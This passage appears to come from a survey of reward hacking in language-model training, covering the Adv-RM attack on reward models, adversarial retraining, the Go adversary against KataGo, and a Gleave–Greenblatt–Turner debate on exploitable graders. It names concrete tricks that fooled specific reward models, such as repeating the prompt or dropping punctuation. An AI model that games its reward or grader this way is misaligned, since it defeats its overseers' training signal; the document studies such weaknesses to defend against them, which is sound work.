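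The two searches differed far more in how much computation they needed. Forcing a single output token took about 12 replacements, or some 600,000 trials. The activation attack used at most 300 gradient steps to force a couple of dozen tokens.

If these ratios held for a reward model with a 16-bit score, setting the score exactly would take 8 to 24 tokens, a small part of an ordinary answer. But Fort did not test reward models, and the attack does not limit the size of the change. Controlling the score also does not necessarily mean fooling the reward model, since a good answer can also get a high score.

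### Policies trained to fool reward models

Bukharin and colleagues tested for fooling directly by training a policy to find bad responses with high scores. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as long as the target model's score R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the policy gets a much lower reward. The second model's score R₂ stands in for human judgement, on the assumption that a response is probably bad if one model likes it and the other strongly dislikes it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the policy gained far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first.

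The policy started from an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights. It learned from sampled responses and their scores, without the reward models' gradients. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the adversarial response higher than an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

| Target reward model | Policy trained to fool it | Policy trained too long on its score | Replacing words with synonyms |
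|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion weights | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion weights | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each figure comes from about 50 responses and has a standard error of up to 6 points. The policy found a different trick for each target. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to responses without punctuation. The tricks transferred weakly or not at all to the other models. Some also fooled an AI judge, Llama 405B, which put the success rate against Llama-Nemotron at 24%, while people put it at 83%.

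The policy trained too long shows how much the search matters. It was trained only to raise the reward model's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a simulated version of the test, where another reward model stood in for human judgement, many of its responses were still good apart from quirks such as heavy formatting. With the published settings, a run of 240 steps involves at most about 61,000 responses, so a trick with a starting probability of one in a million had at most a 6% chance of appearing even once, unless training made it more likely.

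Reward models thus had serious weaknesses that sampling could find, but optimizing for the score alone mostly missed them in that time. Success depended heavily on the exact objective. In the simulated test, under a stricter definition of success, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut this to 16%, and removing the requirement of a high target score cut it to zero.

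Bukharin and colleagues did not vary response length, so their results show that reward models have weaknesses that can be found, but not that the number of output dimensions causes them.

#### Training against the attack

The researchers next added about 1,000 fooling responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response as the preferred answer. They trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on these reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, but the whole procedure took three times as much computation.

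However, Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss a bad response that both score highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Gleave and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they retrained a victim against its adversary in the blocking game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary won at least as often as the original had before the retraining, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it.

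### The dispute over exploitable scorers

Gleave expects policies to exploit the models that score them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, explains why. Most plans for making advanced AI safe use a helper model to train or check the main system. If the main system trains on the helper's scores, training rewards it for finding the helper's mistakes. The essay rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and lower for imitation learning, in which a system copies human examples and is not rewarded for fooling a scorer.

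The essay's main evidence that greater ability will not solve the problem comes from the board game Go. KataGo plays better than any human, but an adversary trained with less than 14% as much computing power won 97% of its games against KataGo. A later adversary still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions. The researchers had expected a Go program to be unusually hard to exploit because its whole purpose is to withstand opponents. They estimate a 35% chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness, and they favour alignment methods that still work when the helper models have weaknesses.

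Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks this overstates the problem for RLHF when people keep giving feedback during training. If the policy starts to exploit the reward model, the bad responses appear among those that people rate, and their ratings correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate for what the current policy writes, so adversarial inputs elsewhere don't matter. On this view, a fragile reward model requires extra human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer. Greenblatt accepts that the responses must not fool the people rating them.

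Gleave agrees that repeated feedback turns the problem into one of sample efficiency, meaning how many ratings training needs, but thinks the number could become impractical. Suppose a reward model has 30 weaknesses that a policy can combine in any way. Thirty corrections are enough if each fixes one weakness wherever it appears, but people may have to make about a billion if each fixes only one combination. Nobody has measured which case large reward models are closer to. Gleave also points out that feedback stops helping when the responses are too complex for people to judge.

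The two positions differ mainly over how far the geometric argument extends. Greenblatt's argument works if people can correct the reward model faster than the policy finds new weaknesses. Adv-RM's hardened reward models succeeded after two rounds, which mildly supports this view, although the method generated its corrections automatically and tested them against one kind of attack.

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objects to designing an agent whose goal is to find plans that a grader will rate highly. He compares such an agent to a child who cares only about his mother's opinion of his behaviour. At first the child behaves as if he values hard work, but as he gets cleverer he finds ways to impress her without working. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands a powerful search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. He recommends designs in which the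 agent cares about the goal itself.

This is a strong form of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then has a score of about 4.6, half of which is error. Its true value is still 2.3 standard deviations above average, so the selection was worthwhile.

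Now suppose one plan in a million is an exploit with an error of 100. A search of 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of including an exploit. With the same grader, a search of a billion plans includes about 1,000 exploits and almost certainly chooses one.

Turner does not extend this objection to using a grader in training. A policy that learns from graded samples can come to value good work without searching for outputs that the grader would score highly, and training does not reward an exploit that the policy never samples.
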